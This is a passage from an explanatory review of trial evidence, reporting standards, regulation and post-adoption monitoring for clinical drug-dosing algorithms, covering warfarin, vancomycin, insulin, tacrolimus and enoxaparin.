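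However, the 400 patients had chosen their own groups. Those who chose the software also got remote follow-up and reminders, while the others arranged their own check-ups at hospitals of their choice. Li and colleagues matched 118 pairs of patients on characteristics such as age, sex and other illnesses, but nobody had recorded how reliably each patient took the tablets. Both matched groups had about ten INR tests per patient, so more frequent testing does not explain the result. Better follow-up might explain it, and the study design cannot separate the effect of follow-up from that of the network.

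The safety figures also need correcting. The paper reports adverse event rates of 9.6% and 19.7% for the matched groups, but its counts of 18 and 37 out of 118 give rates of 15% and 31%.

Random assignment would have dealt with the patients' own choices. To isolate the network, both groups would also have needed the same follow-up.

### COAG and EU-PACT

Two trials published together in 2013 are the classic test of whether more accurate dose prediction improves care. Both used patients' genes to choose the first doses of warfarin. Their algorithms were regression formulas, not neural networks.

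In COAG, Kimmel and colleagues randomly assigned 1,015 American patients to a dosing formula that used genetic data or one that did not. In EU-PACT, Pirmohamed and colleagues assigned 455 patients in the United Kingdom and Sweden to a formula that used genetic data or to standard starting doses.

| | COAG | EU-PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Formula without genes | Standard starting doses |
| Period measured | First 4 weeks | First 12 weeks |
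| Time in therapeutic range, with genes | 45.2% | 67.4% |
| Time in therapeutic range, comparator | 45.4% | 60.3% |

Black patients made up about a quarter of COAG. Genetic dosing kept them in the target range 35.2% of the time, compared with 43.5% for the formula without genetic data. The genetic formula included variants that are common in Europeans but left out others found mainly in people of African ancestry. A patient with one of the missing variants could therefore get too high a dose. Nearly all the EU-PACT patients were white.

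Researchers have offered other explanations for the disagreement. COAG had the tougher comparator, a formula without genetic data that already adjusts for age, weight and other medicines. EU-PACT used a rapid test that gave the genotype before the first dose, while many COAG patients started warfarin before their result arrived. Because the trials differed in all these ways, they cannot show which difference mattered. A later trial, GIFT (2017), suggests that the comparator does not fully explain the disagreement. Like COAG, it compared genetic dosing with a clinical formula, in about 1,600 older and mostly white patients having hip or knee replacements. The combined rate of major bleeding, very high INR, clots and death was 10.8% with genetic dosing and 14.7% without.

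COAG gives more reason for caution about cross-validated dosing models. During development, its formula with genetic data explained about half of the variation in warfarin dose, while its formula without genetic data explained about a fifth. That is a very large improvement for a prediction study, but it made no difference to patients' average time in range. Doctors measure the INR within days and correct the dose, so an error in the first dose does not last long.

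### Recent trials of dosing algorithms

Trials from 2025 and 2026 cover several of the drugs for which researchers build dosing models. Two tested the same software for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. *A Multicentric, Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial* (De Cock, 2025) studied critically ill children, and *Impact of model-informed precision dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion* (Deschepper, 2026) studied adults in ordinary wards. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine-learning system for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. *Tacrolimus dosing in liver transplant recipients using phenotypic personalized medicine* (Khong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm that adapts to each patient's response. *Personalised approach to venous thromboembolism prophylaxis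 in heavier critically ill patients (PROSPER)* (2026) tested written rules for enoxaparin, a form of heparin.

| Trial | Patients | Comparator | Main result, algorithm against comparator | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Cock, vancomycin | 314 children | Usual dosing and blood tests | Reached target exposure: 71.8% against 53.9% | Kidney injury or death: 12.4% against 16.9%, not significant |
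| Deschepper, vancomycin | 155 adults | Usual dosing and blood tests | Reached target exposure: 72.4% against 47.3% | Kidney injury: 9.1% in both groups |
| Ying and colleagues, insulin | 149 adults | Senior specialists | Time in glucose range: 76.4% against 73.6% | No severe low glucose in either group |
| Kobayati and colleagues, insulin | 84 adults | App that did not adapt | HbA1c, a measure of average glucose: 8.1% against 8.5% | No severe low glucose in either group |
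| Khong and colleagues, tacrolimus | 62 adults | Doctors' dosing | Fewer large deviations from the target level | No increase in adverse events |
| PROSPER, enoxaparin | 50 adults | Fixed dose | Drug levels under the safety limit: 88% against 100% | The main result was itself a safety measure |

Five of the six algorithms did at least as well as the comparator on a blood measurement. None of the trials showed a significant reduction in harm, and most were too small to detect one. If the software really cut kidney injury or death in children from 16.9% to 12.4%, a trial would need about 1,900 children to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, six times as many as the De Cock trial had. One child in the software group died after a toxic vancomycin level and kidney failure, but the investigators judged a link to the dose calculation unlikely.

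The adult vancomycin trial shows how much can depend on the comparator. The target was a total exposure over 24 hours (AUC) of 400 to 600 mg·h/L. During a steady infusion, exposure is the blood level multiplied by 24. For some patients, usual care aimed at a level of 20 to 25 mg/L, which gives an exposure of 480 to 600. For the others it aimed at 25 to 30 mg/L, which gives 600 to 720, so doctors who met that target overshot the trial's. Deschepper split the results by which range usual care aimed at. With the higher range, 37% of usual-care patients reached the trial's target, compared with 76% in the software group. With the lower range, 61% did, compared with 68% in the software group, and the difference was not significant. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that the hospital could have had much of the benefit by lowering the target blood level in its protocol.

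Ying and colleagues compared the system with a much stronger group, specialists with more than ten years' experience. Their trial could show only that the system was not much worse than these specialists, and it did. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, within the preset limit of 6 points worse. Doctors adopted 752 of the system's 760 recommendations. The trial lasted five days in specialist wards and excluded patients with severe kidney disease, severe infections or surgery, whose insulin needs are often the hardest to judge.

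The result from Kobayati and colleagues is harder to interpret. HbA1c fell by 0.40 points more with the adaptive app (interval 0.05 to 0.75), but glucose sensors showed no difference in time in range. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that the sensors were not accurate enough and the trial was too small. The participants also knew which app they had.

For tacrolimus, *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* reports that patients in the algorithm group also left hospital 33% sooner. Zarrinpar, Ho and colleagues report in *Artificial Intelligence Based Dosing of Tacrolimus* that there were no adverse events related to dosing. The reduction in hospital stay is surprisingly large for somewhat steadier drug levels. With 62 patients, a few very long stays in one group could account for much of it, so the result needs repeating in a larger trial.

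PROSPER missed its safety criterion, which required 95% of drug levels in the algorithm group to stay under the limit. Two of the 17 levels exceeded it. With so few measurements, even one level over the limit would have meant failure, because 16 out of 17 is 94%. The 95% interval for the share of levels under the limit runs from 66% to 97%, so the trial raises concern about the dosing rules but does not prove them unsafe.

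### Trials that found no benefit

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomized trials, two of which tested systems that learn from a patient's past meals and doses. One of these systems, ABC4D, did not improve time in range over 12 weeks. Users accepted 79% of its meal doses, compared with 94% of those from an ordinary calculator, so a lack of trust may have been part of the problem. The other, PEPPER, did not significantly improve time in range either (62.5% against 58.4%), although its trial stopped early when a manufacturer discontinued a device. Kobayati and colleagues cite a third null trial, which tested a system called InControl Advice in 80 people.

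In one of the clearest successes in the review, a voice assistant that used hardly any prediction asked patients with type 2 diabetes for their morning glucose and adjusted their insulin by rules that clinicians had approved. After eight weeks, 81% had their glucose under control, compared with 25% under standard care. The assistant changed the dose 7.3 times on average, compared with 1.6 times for clinicians. Such patients may benefit more from frequent adjustment with simple rules than from a more accurate model consulted every few months.

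In anaesthesia, the better-tested systems are closed loops, which measure a patient's response and adjust the drug automatically. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (2026) pooled trials of systems that control blood pressure during surgery. The systems kept pressure on target better than manual control did, with no significant difference in adverse events or length of intensive care. *Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (2026) used an easier test, measuring how often an AI system's advice agreed with anaesthetists at six centres. Agreement was highest for the depth of anaesthesia, but the paper states that agreement does not establish safety.

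### Whether a trial for every model is too slow

Critics of this sequence point out that trials take longer than models stay in use. Ying and colleagues finished recruiting in September 2022 and published in May 2025. A hospital could have retrained its network several times in that period, and the published result would then describe a version no longer in use. Trials are also expensive, and while researchers wait for results, patients continue to get doses that are known to be often wrong.

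Much of the delay is avoidable. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends silent trials and off-policy evaluation as cheap ways to decide which models are worth testing in a full trial. PROSPER ran inside the hospital's electronic records, which can reduce the cost of recruiting patients and collecting data. A trial can also test a dosing policy instead of one fixed set of weights. The policy would specify the inputs, the dose limits, the blood tests and the rules for retraining. A new version of the model that followed the policy would need only a silent run against the old version.

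Trials can be small if drug levels are the main outcome. The Deschepper trial needed only 116 patients to look for a rise from 50% to 75% in the share reaching the target. But drug levels are useful outcomes only to the extent that evidence links them to patients' health, and COAG shows that a better predicted dose may not even improve the blood measurement. A reasonable compromise is to require a trial for the first model of its kind and for any change that could cause serious harm before a blood test would reveal it. Small updates could be allowed on weaker evidence.

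### What the reporting and bias tools ask for

Three tools cover different parts of this process. Researchers following the 27-item TRIPOD+AI checklist report, among other things, where the patients came from, how they chose the sample size, how they handled missing data, how well calibrated the model is, and whether others can obtain the code. Readers can judge a study with PROBAST+AI (2025), which has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. DECIDE-AI (2022) applies to the first live use with doctors, and researchers following it report details of the users, their training, how they used the advice, and any errors or harm.

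A study can complete the TRIPOD+AI checklist and still be unsound. If it had only 20 patients with the outcome and a model with 201 weights, it would rate poorly on PROBAST+AI even if the paper reported both numbers openly.

Most models do badly on such assessments. In 2021 Andaur Navarro and colleagues applied the original PROBAST to 152 machine-learning studies and rated 87% of the analyses at high risk of bias. Common reasons were too few patients with the outcome, poor handling of missing data and failure to allow for overfitting. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* used the same tool on its 14 dosing studies. Eleven were retrospective, and only half included external validation.

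### What regulators require in late 2026

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, not patients, must let them review the basis of each recommendation themselves, and must not analyse medical images or signals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in guidance revised in January 2026. A network that shows doctors a dose with no usable explanation would probably not qualify. An app that recommends insulin doses to patients is a device, and the FDA places insulin adjustment software in its middle risk class. Manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, such as retraining, so that each update does not need a new application.

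These questions can arise before any doctor sees the model's output. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that an American ethics board reviewing a silent run must decide whether the software is a medical device.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation already applies to new dosing software. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess software in any of these classes. A hospital that builds software only for its own patients can avoid much of this process, but it must still meet the basic safety requirements and justify not using an equivalent product on the market.

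The EU's AI Act treats AI in devices that need an independent assessment as high-risk. It adds duties including risk management, checks on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to start in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The device rules still apply in the meantime.

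Neither system requires a randomized trial for every dosing model, so permission to sell a model does not mean that anyone has shown that it improves patients' health.

### Monitoring after adoption

A trial tests a model on the patients and routines of its own period, so after adoption the hospital has to watch for changes in patients, laboratory methods and prescribing. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of brain-scan models, also lists failures and performance in subgroups as things to monitor.

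Accuracy is a poor way to detect faults in a dosing model already in use, because doctors who follow the model make its predictions come true. Counting cases of harm is more reliable but slow. Suppose 5% of patients normally suffer toxicity and a fault in the model doubles that to 10%. A hospital would need about 185 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, which takes nearly two years at 100 patients a year. Early drug levels, missing inputs and the share of recommendations that doctors overrule can reveal a problem within weeks. Hospitals using the same model could also pool their reports of harm.

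Someone must also have the authority to switch the model off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many proposals for assigning that responsibility but little evidence of how hospitals monitor, change or retire their models. The hospital should therefore decide before adoption which results would lead it to suspend the model and how doctors would then choose doses. Staff need to keep practising dosing without the model, or they may lose the ability to do it safely.
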